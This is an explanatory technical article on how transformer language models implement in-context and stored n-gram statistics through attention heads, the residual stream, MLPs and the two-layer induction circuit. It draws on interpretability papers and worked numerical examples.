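# How Transformers Use Preceding Tokens: N-gram Context in Attention Layers and the Residual Stream

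## N-grams, attention and the residual stream

A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. An n-gram model makes the same kind of prediction much more simply, by counting what has followed the last few words elsewhere. Trained transformers often behave like n-gram models on part of their input. Because n-gram rules are easy to write down exactly, researchers have used them to work out which parts of a transformer gather the preceding words, which parts compare them with earlier text, and how many layers this takes.

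### Counting what comes next

The items in the sequence are tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model receives it, usually with a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture describes an algorithm that starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. A space before a word can also change how it is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Researchers use the term "detokenization" for combining such pieces into a single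 representation.

An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model estimates the probability of the last one from the n − 1 before it. What matters most here is how many preceding tokens a prediction depends on, the window length k. So n = k + 1: a bigram has k = 1 and a trigram has k = 2. (Much of the theoretical literature says "conditional k-gram" for an estimate that conditions on k tokens, so a "conditional 1-gram" there is a bigram.)

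The probabilities are estimated by counting. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so the bigram estimate after "I" is 2/3 for "am" and 1/3 for "do". A longer window gives sharper predictions, but more of the possible sequences never appear in the corpus. Gaps occur even at k = 1. In a corpus of 9,332 restaurant queries, "want" follows "i" in 827 of 2,533 cases. The textbook also counts pairs among eight words chosen because they go together, and half of the 64 possible pairs never occur.

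### Stored and in-context n-grams

Those counts come from a training corpus. A transformer can hold similar statistics in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. That is a stored n-gram. But a model can also take its counts from the text it is currently processing, its context, and such a statistic is an in-context n-gram. Suppose the context is

*the cat sat while a cat slept and the cat*

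With k = 1, the model looks for earlier occurrences of "cat". "Sat" followed one and "slept" followed the other, so each gets probability 1/2. With k = 2, the model looks for "the cat", which occurred once before. "Sat" followed it, so "sat" gets probability 1. Both predictions use only counts from the preceding tokens and require no general knowledge about cats.

In general, let the context be $x_1,\dots,x_T$. The in-context estimate takes all positions whose preceding k tokens equal the last k tokens of the context, and returns the share of them that hold each symbol s:

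$$\hat P_k(s \mid x_1,\dots,x_T)=\frac{\#\{\,i:\ x_i=s,\ (x_{i-k},\dots,x_{i-1})=(x_{T-k+1},\dots,x_T)\,\}}{\#\{\,i:\ (x_{i-k},\dots,x_{i-1})=(x_{T-k+1},\dots,x_T)\,\}}$$

Here i runs from k + 1 to T. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, as does most later theory. If the last k tokens have not occurred before, the denominator is zero and the estimate is undefined, which happens more often as k grows.

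In ordinary text, the two kinds are hard to tell apart because a phrase that recurs in the context is often common in the training data too, so researchers use artificial sequences. An order-k Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. With S possible symbols, a table of $S^k$ rows describes the chain, with one row of probabilities for each possible window of k symbols. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers on such chains and draws a new random table for every sequence. Memorized continuations therefore don't help, and the model can predict well only by counting within the sequence.

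The best possible prediction in this setting is also known. If all tables are equally likely, it comes from adding one to the in-context count of every symbol. Suppose there are three symbols and the current one has occurred four times before, with "a" following three of those times. The plain estimate for "a" is 3/4, and the optimal one is (3 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 4/7. The difference shrinks as the sequence gets longer. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) says that random Markov sources "make the learned estimator explicit", so one can compare a model's output with a formula instead of guessing at its strategy. But these sources are less realistic than natural language, where no fixed k covers every dependency. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb "are" depends on "keys", four words back, and the distance could be greater in a longer sentence.

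### One token's path through the network

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, follow a single token from input to output. The model first replaces the token with its embedding, a learned vector of d numbers (512 in the original transformer). This vector starts the token's residual stream. Every later component reads the stream at that position, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. A layer's output stays in the stream unless another layer removes it, and different components can write to different subspaces, roughly separate groups of dimensions, without overwriting each other.

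A transformer stacks many blocks, from 12 to 96 or more, and each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ at every position by three learned matrices. This gives a query (what this position is to match), a key (what other positions match against) and a value (what this position passes on). For position i, the head computes

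$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{(x_iW^Q)\cdot(x_jW^K)}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\text{score}_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\text{score}_{im}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_jW^V\Big)W^O$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle step is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The sums stop at position i because of the causal mask: the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero. Without the mask, the model could simply copy the answer during training.

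The softmax already does the division in the n-gram formula. Suppose a head at the last "cat" in the example gives the same high score to "sat" and "slept" and a very low score to everything else. Each of the two then gets a weight of 1/2, so the head adds half of "sat" and half of "slept" to the stream, which is the in-context estimate for k = 1. An order-k induction head is one whose attention is highest exactly where the preceding k tokens equal the last k tokens of the context. Producing those scores is difficult because the embedding of "sat" contains no information about the "cat" before it.

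The MLP follows attention. It expands the vector at one position (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original design), sets the negative entries to zero and projects the result back down. An MLP can compute new features from what a position already holds, for example that the current token is "cat" and the one before it was "the", but it cannot fetch anything from another position. Layer normalization cannot do so either. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation before each component reads the vector. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

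Many of the clearest results concern attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs or layer normalization. Elhage and colleagues made this simplification partly because they had much less success understanding MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The restriction matters because some tasks that need many layers in an attention-only model need only two or three in a model with MLPs and layer normalization.

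### Attending by distance

The attention formula by itself does not depend on token position. "Cat" has the same embedding at position 2 and at position 10, so a head could not identify the token just before the current one. Positional encodings add this information. The simplest scheme learns a vector for each position and adds it to the embedding. Other schemes incorporate the relative distance between two positions directly into the attention scores.

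Edelman and colleagues give explicit weights for the relative scheme. They set the query matrix to zero, so the content of the current token doesn't affect the scores, and choose a distance vector that is nonzero only for a distance of one. The previous token then gets a score of c, and every other position gets 0. With c = 10 and a hundred visible positions, the previous token receives about 99.6% of the attention, and this share approaches 100% as c grows. A head like this, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward, is called a previous-token head.

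Absolute positions can do the same job if they are encoded as sine and cosine waves. Each position p becomes the point (cos pθ, sin pθ) on a circle, so moving one place along the text rotates the point by θ. A head's query matrix can contain the reverse rotation. The score between positions i and j is then cos((i − 1 − j)θ), which peaks at j = i − 1. Combining several values of θ makes that peak unique. Elhage and colleagues outline this explanation. They found a few mainly positional heads in their trained one-layer models, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

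### Why some lookups must wait for a later layer

A transformer computes all positions in a layer at the same time, from the output of the layer before. This is what makes it fast to train, and it also limits what a head can find. Take the three tokens "the cat sat" and two attention layers, each with one previous-token head. The residual streams then hold the following:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
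| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | the | cat | sat |
| After layer 1 | the | cat, the | sat, cat |
| After layer 2 | the | cat, the | sat, cat, the |

In layer 1, the head at position 3 reads position 2 and gets only "cat", because the head at position 2 is retrieving "the" at the same time and has not yet added it to the residual stream. Position 3 can't read both words from position 2 until layer 2.

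A lookup must happen in a later layer than any other lookup whose result its query, key or value depends on. For example, a head searching for a token that came after "cat" gives "sat" a high score only if the key for "sat" contains "cat", which an earlier layer must have put there. Distance alone does not require a second layer, since a head that attends two places back could have brought "the" to position 3 in layer 1.

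A single layer can get around this only by being very large. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer model that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and returns its successor must be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that does the same. In *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the bound is that the size of the single layer must grow at least in proportion to the number of tokens in the sequence.

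A chain of twenty lookups can take fewer than twenty layers. In the table, every position holds its own token and the previous one after layer 1. A second-layer head that attends two places back would therefore pick up two new tokens, and position n would hold four. The same kind of doubling works for lookups by content. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports training models with two to six layers on chains in which each token found becomes the next one to search for. Each added layer roughly doubled the length of chain that the models could handle. The two-layer models could do a single lookup but had error rates of at least 10% on longer chains.

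Some chains do not allow this shortcut. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in succession unless it is very large. However, each function in that proof takes a second argument as well as the previous step's result. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that it appears to be an open question whether such a bound holds for plain chains of lookups.

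### Reaching a token and holding it in usable form

From the first layer on, a head can attend to any earlier token, but this is much less than having the last k tokens available for comparison, because a head's output is a weighted average, and an average can lose the order of its inputs. For example, if "the" is the vector (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), a head that attends equally to the two tokens outputs (½, ½) for both "the cat" and "cat the".

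A transformer can preserve token order by giving each distance its own head, as in a construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, so that the token one back is written to one subspace of the stream and the token two back to another. This takes k heads for a window of k tokens. A single head can also preserve order by weighting the tokens unequally. With weight ¾ on the farther token and ¼ on the nearer, "the cat" becomes (¾, ¼) and "cat the" becomes (¼, ¾). *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this with weights in the proportion 1, 3, 9 and so on, which preserve the identity and order of k tokens in one sum.

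Matching also needs two different windows. With k = 2 in the earlier example, the final position must hold "the cat" as the last two tokens, including the current one. The position of "sat" must hold "the cat" as the two tokens before it, separate from "sat" itself, which the head will copy. The two records must be encoded so that their dot product is highest when they match.

A record of earlier tokens can be present in the residual stream without affecting the prediction. Researchers test for an effect with activation patching, in which they copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) applies this to a model that appeared to follow chains of up to 80 relations after training on chains of at most 40. The researchers replaced the internal states for a 60-relation chain, one at a time, with the corresponding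 states from a random chain. The replacements that most affected the correct answer were concentrated near the end of the chain. The model had learned to map the last few relations directly to an answer, so its effective window was short even though attention could reach all 60.

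## N-gram tables stored in the weights of small models

A transformer with no attention layers has a window of only one token. It looks up the embedding of the current token, passes it straight to the unembedding matrix and predicts from the result. Let $e_a$ be a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place that belongs to token a (a "one-hot" vector), and write $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. The logits, which are the scores for the next token before the final softmax, are then

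$$\text{logits}=e_a\,W_E\,W_U$$

The product $W_EW_U$ is a table with a row for every current token and a column for every possible next token, and $e_a$ selects row a. Earlier tokens do not appear in the formula, so any two texts that end in the same token get the same prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a table works best when it holds the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. For the "I am Sam" corpus, the row for "I" would contain log 2/3 under "am", log 1/3 under "do" and very negative numbers everywhere else. The softmax turns these back into 2/3 and 1/3.

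Every larger transformer contains the same product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, because its residual stream also carries the embedding directly to the unembedding. The table given by this product no longer has to match the bigram statistics by itself, since other components predict part of them. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often covers word pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

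The table's entries can't all vary independently. With 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries, but a model with a 512-dimensional stream builds it from two matrices with about 51 million numbers in total. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows the effect in a trained one-layer model with an MLP, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional stream. In the direct-path row for the fragment "IN", the largest entry belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths push "utions" down, so the entry's effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective entries in the row. Ranking the entries by effect instead of size puts plausible continuations at the top, with "T" first and "E" second. A large number in a stored table is therefore not good evidence that the model relies on it.

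### One head, two tables

A single attention layer without an MLP adds one term per head. If $e_i$ is now the one-hot vector of the token at position i, and positional encodings are left out, the logits at position i are

$$\text{logits}_i=e_i\,W_EW_U+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}\alpha^h_{ij}\;e_j\,W_E\,W^V_hW^O_h\,W_U$$

where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head h pays from position i to position j. These weights come from the attention scores as usual, and in a one-layer model each score depends only on the tokens at the two positions.

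Each head amounts to two tables, each with one entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens. The query-key (QK) table scores every pair of a current token B and an earlier token A. The output-value (OV) table gives, for every A and every possible next token C, how much an attention weight of 1 on A adds to the logit of C. Elhage and colleagues call the combined pattern "A … B, then C" a skip-trigram, where any number of tokens can separate A and B. In a trained model, they found "Israel … K, then nes", which produces the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

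"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that most heads in its one-layer models copy. When one of these heads attends to a token, it mainly raises the logit of that same token. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model did this to a significant degree. The QK table limits copying to places where the token could plausibly come next. The copied token comes from the context, but the weights store where it fits, as a statistic much like a bigram. Some heads handle split words in this way. At the fragment "R", they attend to an earlier "Ralph" that is a single token, and predict "alph". This works only for pairs that the weights already link. A model of reasonable size needs a second layer to find an earlier occurrence of an arbitrary token and copy its successor.

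### Why "keep … in mind" also promotes "keep … in bay"

Suppose one head has to store both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It pays some attention to "keep" from "in" and some from "at", and its OV row for "keep" raises both "mind" and "bay". Let the attention be 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and let the OV entries be 4 for "mind" and 5 for "bay". The head then adds the following to the logits:

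| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| at | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 |

The wrong continuation "in bay" gets a bigger boost than the right one. Other numbers would change the sizes of the boosts but not remove the problem. Every entry is an attention weight times an OV entry, so the product of the two correct boosts always equals the product of the two wrong ones (here both are 4). If both correct boosts are positive, both wrong ones are too. The head can only multiply a function of A and B by a function of A and C, but the phrase depends on all three tokens at once.

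Elhage and colleagues saw such errors frequently but did not measure how much they reduced prediction accuracy. The effect of these two errors is probably small. The direct path can give low scores to "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at", and because both word pairs are rare in any text, lowering their scores everywhere does little harm. That correction would not work for a continuation that is wrong after "keep" but common otherwise.

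A head's OV table depends only on the earlier token, so it gives the same output for every phrase that starts with "keep". Two heads could store one phrase each, but as *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out, a model soon runs out of heads if it needs a new one for every such phrase.

### What the softmax adds

Elhage and colleagues describe the whole one-layer model as a bigram table combined with several tables of skip-trigrams. This equivalence is not exact because a head's attention weights must sum to one, which makes the weight on each token depend on the other tokens in the context.

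For instance, suppose a head at "in" gives "keep" an attention score of 5, "warehouse" a score of 10, and everything else 0. Attention to "keep" raises the logit of "mind", and attention to "warehouse" raises the logit of "stock". In a text with "keep" and ten unrelated tokens, "keep" receives 94% of the attention. If the text also contains "warehouse", as in "the warehouse will keep the part in", the share of "keep" falls below 1% and the boost to "mind" almost disappears. A sum of skip-trigrams cannot reproduce this drop. It could include a negative entry for "warehouse … in mind", but that would also lower the logit of "mind" in texts where "keep" never occurs.

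Much of the original account still holds. The direct-path table is exact, and so is the OV table, in that a given amount of attention to A always changes the logits by the same amount. With the attention weights from a run held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The QK scores are also exact, but a token's share of attention depends on the scores of the other tokens in the context as well as its own. Elhage and colleagues note this dependence themselves, and add that scores for different current tokens are not directly comparable. The largest entries in the QK and OV tables are therefore good candidates for skip-trigrams, but the strength of those skip-trigrams depends on the text.

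Competition for attention can even repair the "keep" error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) analyzes a two-head toy model of skip-trigrams that all begin with the same token. Translated into the present example, it works like this:

- Head 1 always attends to the current token. At "in" it raises "mind", and at "at" it raises "bay".
- Head 2 attends to "keep" if the context contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head 1 added.

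"Mind" becomes more likely after "in" only when "keep" came earlier, and "bay" does not become more likely after "in". Two heads can store many such skip-trigrams without error. The models that Anthropic trained on the task were less neatly divided, however, and each head stored a subset of the skip-trigrams.

An MLP can address this problem more directly. After attention, the stream at "in" contains both "in" and whatever the head brought from "keep", so an MLP can respond to the pair. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) makes these responses readable with a bilinear MLP, which multiplies pairs of inputs. For each next token C, the weights give an explicit table of interactions between an earlier token A and the current token B. When C was a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head corresponded to a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or a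 colon. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) instead proposes adding a term to attention that depends on three tokens together.

### An exact n-gram model from n − 1 heads

An n-gram fixes the position of every token in its window, unlike a skip-trigram, which leaves the distance between A and B open. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that a one-layer transformer with n − 1 heads and hard attention can reproduce any n-gram model exactly, assigning the same probability to every string. Hard attention replaces the softmax by giving all the weight to the highest-scoring position, or splitting it equally among tied positions.

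To predict the token after position i, the heads read positions i, i − 1, and so on back to i − n + 2, one position each. For a 4-gram model, these are the current token and the two before it. (The formal lemma in the appendix starts at i − 1, one place too far back, but starting its index from zero fixes this.) The heads choose where to attend by position, regardless of the tokens' content. Position t is encoded as the unit vector $(\sqrt{1/t},\sqrt{1-1/t})$. A head that looks back h places uses the encoding of i as its query and the encoding of j + h as the key at each position j. The dot product of two unit vectors reaches its maximum of 1 only when they are equal, which happens at j = i − h.

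The proof needs hard attention because nearby positions get almost equal scores. For a head at position 4 that attends to the previous position, position 3 scores 1, but positions 2 and 4 score 0.996 and 0.998, so an ordinary softmax would divide its attention almost evenly among the three. At position 100, the gap between the two highest scores is only about one ten-millionth. Other positional encodings separate the positions much better, so the problem comes as much from this encoding as from the softmax. Even with those encodings, softmax attention never gives an unwanted position a weight of exactly zero. Svete and Cotterell conjecture, but do not prove, that softmax models can approximate n-gram models whose strings have a finite average length.

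Each head delivers its token as a one-hot vector in a separate group of dimensions. An MLP then combines them, with one unit for every possible window. For n = 4, the unit for "quick brown fox" can add the three entries that should be 1, subtract 2 and set any negative result to zero. It outputs 1 if all three tokens match and 0 otherwise. The output matrix has a column for each window that contains the log probabilities of all next tokens, so the one active unit selects the right column. (The entries may be minus infinity, to allow for probabilities of zero.)

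The attention-only models lacked this last step. Their heads can only add separate contributions to the logits, whereas this step has no effect unless the whole window matches, so it never boosts a wrong combination. The construction proves that the architecture can express every n-gram model, but it stores the entire table, which requires $S^{n-1}$ units for an alphabet of S symbols. For 50,000 tokens and n = 4, that is 125 trillion units.

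### The same model from n − 1 layers

Svete and Cotterell's other main construction uses a single head per layer and n − 1 layers. Every head attends to the position just before. The residual stream has n − 1 slots, each large enough for a one-hot vector, and the embedding fills only the first. Layer ℓ then computes

$$x_i^{(\ell)}=x_i^{(\ell-1)}+x_{i-1}^{(\ell-1)}M_\ell$$

where the matrix $M_\ell$ takes the contents of slot ℓ, moves them to slot ℓ + 1 and discards everything else.

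Take n = 4 and the text "the quick brown fox". At the position of "fox", the stream develops as follows:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | fox | empty | empty |
| After layer 1 | fox | brown | empty |
| After layer 2 | fox | brown | quick |
| After layer 3 | fox | brown | quick |

The tokens arrive as in the earlier example of "the cat sat": layer 2 can bring "quick" to "fox" because layer 1 has already copied it to the position of "brown". With a vocabulary of just "the", "quick", "brown", "fox" and "jumps", in that order, the stream after layer 2 is

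$$(0,0,0,1,0\;\mid\;0,0,1,0,0\;\mid\;0,1,0,0,0)$$

plus four dimensions for position. From here the same MLP and output matrix look up the probabilities for the next token.

Layer 3 has no tokens left to copy. The proof counts the embedding as its first step, so the copying takes n − 2 attention layers, one fewer than the n − 1 in the theorem. This fits the zero-layer model, which handles bigrams (n = 2) without attention. For longer windows, even n − 2 is more than the minimum, because heads in later layers could look back more than one position and copy several slots at once.

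Both constructions omit layer normalization and pad the start of the string with a special symbol. Svete and Cotterell also describe a version with one layer and one head, which packs the window into the decimal digits of a vector and needs more precision as the string grows. All three constructions produce identical probabilities, so Svete and Cotterell warn that checking where individual heads attend is not enough to tell whether a model has learned an n-gram table.

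### Whether training finds such solutions

Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, generated random n-gram models and trained small transformers of the GPT-2 type on 50,000 strings from each, with an average length of about 40 symbols. In some of the n-gram models, every window had its own arbitrary probabilities. In others, the probabilities came from a formula with shared parameters, so that similar windows had similar continuations. The researchers compared the transformers with classical counting methods and with a "neural n-gram" model, a small network that receives the last few symbols ready-made and has no attention. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true model, which is zero for a perfect match. For n = 6, the averages were:

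| Probabilities | Alphabet size | Counting | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary | 8 | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary | 12 | 17.3 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Arbitrary | 16 | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared | 8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Shared | 12 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Shared | 16 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

With 16 symbols, there are about a million possible windows and only about two million training symbols, so every method had little data for each window. With 8 symbols, there are 32,768 windows, each observed about 60 times on average. In that case counting came close to the true model, but the transformers failed badly. The neural n-gram model failed almost as badly, even though it did not have to collect the tokens in the window. This suggests that the transformers struggled mostly with learning an arbitrary table, and much less with collecting the tokens to look up.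 For bigrams, where the table is tiny, transformers did as well as counting.

The comparison reverses on large enough problems, where models with shared parameters do better than counting. With n = 12 and 256 symbols, the divergence was 89.9 for counting, 34.0 for transformers and 11.2 for the neural n-gram model. Counting treats each window of eleven symbols as unrelated to the others, and most of these windows never recur. The neural n-gram model may do better than transformers here partly because transformers have to learn which positions matter.

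Svete and colleagues also checked which design choices were associated with a better fit. More layers and more heads both helped, in line with the theory. Sparsemax, a replacement for the softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero, helped slightly. Svete and Cotterell have a version of their theorem for sparsemax. All three choices mattered much less than whether the n-gram model shared its parameters across symbols.

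None of this shows that training produces either construction. Svete and colleagues measured how well the predictions fit, not what the heads attended to. Their networks were also far too narrow for the constructions as written. The one for n = 6 and 8 symbols needs 32,768 units for its windows, but the trained models had a hidden size of 512. For ordinary text, there is some evidence against a literal match. The heads in Svete and Cotterell's constructions use position alone, but *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) notes that in transformers trained on simple stories, some heads go by position but most respond to the meaning of the tokens.

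## The two-layer induction circuit

If a word pair has already occurred in the current text, a model can use it to predict the second word when the first appears again, even if it has learned nothing about either word. Stored n-grams can't do this for a pair that never occurred in training. For k = 1, the model has to find where the current token occurred before and copy the token that followed. Elhage and colleagues found that in two-layer attention-only models, a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second do this together.

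### A repeated sequence, position by position

Suppose the text is "lamp seven moss lamp seven moss". The three words have no connection to one another, so stored statistics are of little use. The two layers do the following at each position:

| Position | Own token | Token before (added by layer 1) | Induction head attends to | Token it promotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | lamp | none | no match | none |
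| 2 | seven | lamp | no match | none |
| 3 | moss | seven | no match | none |
| 4 | lamp | moss | position 2 | seven |
| 5 | seven | lamp | position 3 | moss |
| 6 | moss | seven | position 4 | lamp |

After layer 1, position 2 holds two records in separate subspaces: its own token is "seven", and the token before it was "lamp".

In layer 2, the induction head takes its query from a position's own token and its keys from each position's record of the previous token. At position 4, the query is "lamp". It matches the key at position 2 because the token there, "seven", came after "lamp", so the head attends to "seven" rather than to the earlier "lamp". The value comes from the token at position 2, so the head adds "seven" to the stream at position 4, and the unembedding turns this into a higher logit for "seven".

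With one-hot vectors, let "lamp" be (1, 0, 0), "seven" (0, 1, 0) and "moss" (0, 0, 1). The query at position 4 is (1, 0, 0), and the keys at positions 1 to 4 are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only the key at position 2 has a nonzero dot product with the query. If the head multiplies the dot products by 10, the scores are 0, 10, 0 and 0, and position 2 receives 99.99% of the attention. For the queries at positions 1 to 3, all the scores are zero, so this handmade head would spread its attention evenly and add a mix of unrelated tokens. The trained heads avoid this problem by attending to a special token at the start of the text when they find no match, so they add next to nothing.

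Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can represent the in-context estimate for k = 1 exactly, using a residual stream of 3S + 2 dimensions for S symbols. These dimensions hold three one-hot vectors (for the position's own token, the token before it, and the output) and two extra numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this construction would need 150,002 dimensions, so a real model has to store the same information in a more compressed form.

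### Composition through keys, queries and values

To see how the previous-token head's output reaches the induction head, let $u_j$ be the embedding of the token at position j, and suppose that the previous-token head attends only to position j − 1. Write M for the product of its value and output matrices. After layer 1, the stream at position j is $x_j=u_j+u_{j-1}M$. Now let $B=W^Q(W^K)^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$ combine the induction head's query and key matrices. Its score for attending from i to j is $x_iBx_j^\top$, which multiplies out to

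$$\text{score}_{ij}=u_iBu_j^\top+\underbrace{u_iBM^\top u_{j-1}^\top}_{\text{K-composition}}+\underbrace{u_{i-1}MBu_j^\top}_{\text{Q-composition}}+\underbrace{u_{i-1}MBM^\top u_{j-1}^\top}_{\text{both}}$$

A one-layer model has only the term $u_iBu_j^\top$, which compares the current token with the token at j. The K-composition term compares the current token with the token before j. Elhage and colleagues chose the name because the earlier head's output enters the later head through its key. For an induction head, this term has to be large whenever the two tokens are the same. The term marked "both" compares the token before i with the token before j, which becomes useful for windows longer than one token.

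Q-composition instead puts the earlier head's output into the query. This does not produce induction with a previous-token head, but it can with another kind of first-layer head. At the second "lamp", this head has to ignore the current position, which also holds "lamp", and attend to the first "lamp". It copies that token's positional encoding, "position 1". A second-layer head then shifts the encoding by one place and uses "position 2" as its query. Elhage and colleagues mention this alternative, a form of pointer arithmetic, for models that keep positional encodings in the residual stream.

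Composition through values, or V-composition, changes what a head copies but not where it attends. It can't replace the induction circuit because, although a second-layer head could attend to the first "lamp" and copy whatever layer 1 had gathered there, "seven" comes later in the text, and the causal mask prevents position 1 from receiving it. V-composition can do other things, such as bring "the" to "sat" through two previous-token heads in the earlier example. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it behaves like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns.

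### Evidence from the trained weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for all three kinds of composition in one of their trained two-layer models. For each pair of heads, they multiplied the matrices that connect them and compared the size of the product with what random matrices would give. Their corrected results show strong K-composition between the previous-token head and induction heads. They also show that two induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The trained model's circuit is therefore more complex than the minimal version in the table above. The results first published showed K-composition between a single first-layer head and several induction heads, and no other significant composition. Because of a bug, that analysis had measured how far the induction heads' queries used the same subspace that the previous-token head wrote to.

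V-composition matters little for this model's predictions. To test this, Elhage and colleagues recorded all the attention patterns in a normal run. They then reran the model with those patterns fixed and removed every contribution that passes through the values of two heads in succession. The loss hardly changed. Fixing the patterns leaves K- and Q-composition intact, so the test isolates the effect of V-composition.

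The proposed circuit also has implications for the weights. The K-composition term amounts to a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, and entries should be high where the two tokens are the same. The head's OV table should raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues checked both tables by their eigenvalues. A table's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here holds the effect of each token on itself, so mostly positive eigenvalues indicate matching or copying. All the induction heads scored close to the maximum on both tables. This result isn't circular, because although the researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, that composition could just as well have been negative. However, the eigenvalues only describe an average, and a table with positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens against themselves.

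I find a simple behavioral test more persuasive than any evidence from the weights. Elhage and colleagues drew a sequence of random tokens and repeated it three times.

 The induction heads attended to the right successors even though the text resembled nothing in the training data. Stored bigrams cannot explain that.

### How a head finds the previous position

The circuit depends on a head that can locate the preceding position. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads each, learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that these vectors lie along a helix. A previous-token head might work by taking the current token's position on the helix and moving back one step.

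An experiment on the model rules out this simple version. It replaced the position vectors with averages over groups of ten, so ten neighboring positions shared the same vector. The main previous-token heads kept nearly the same attention patterns, and the model's predictions barely changed. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100.

The missing information comes from the causal mask. Some heads in the earliest blocks attend roughly evenly to everything before them. Because each position can attend to one more token than the last, the output of these heads varies with position, and later blocks can use it as a more precise positional signal. Feeding the model a single word repeated 1,024 times makes it possible to measure this signal, because only position varies. The resulting vectors also form a helix, but a different one from the original. Averaging these vectors in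 groups of ten just before the third block badly damages that block's previous-token head.

The early previous-token heads, in blocks two to four, use the signal indirectly. Their scores rise toward later positions, and the mask removes everything after the current one, so the current position would normally score highest. But the heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current token, including the current token itself. Suppose the scores for the last four positions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the penalty lowers the current position's score from 4 to 0. The previous position now has the highest score, and the softmax gives it 64% of the attention. This is close to the behavior of one of these heads, which gives the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined. The method is weaker when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the penalty then falls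 on the previous position too.

A head in the fifth block is far more precise and gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Its scores have a sharp peak at the previous position instead of a dip at the current one. It seems to combine the rough signals of at least six earlier heads, since averaging the positional signal just before the fifth block does it little harm, but preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in the first four blocks disrupts its pattern.

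This head's output helps the model copy repeated text. In one prompt, "turtle" followed "ninja", and when "ninja" appeared again, the model predicted "turtle" with 99% probability. Redirecting the fifth-block head to record "ninja" as the token before "pirate", and doubling its output, raised the probability of "pirate" to 65% and lowered that of "turtle" to 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction changed little, perhaps because later heads also use the rougher signals from earlier blocks.

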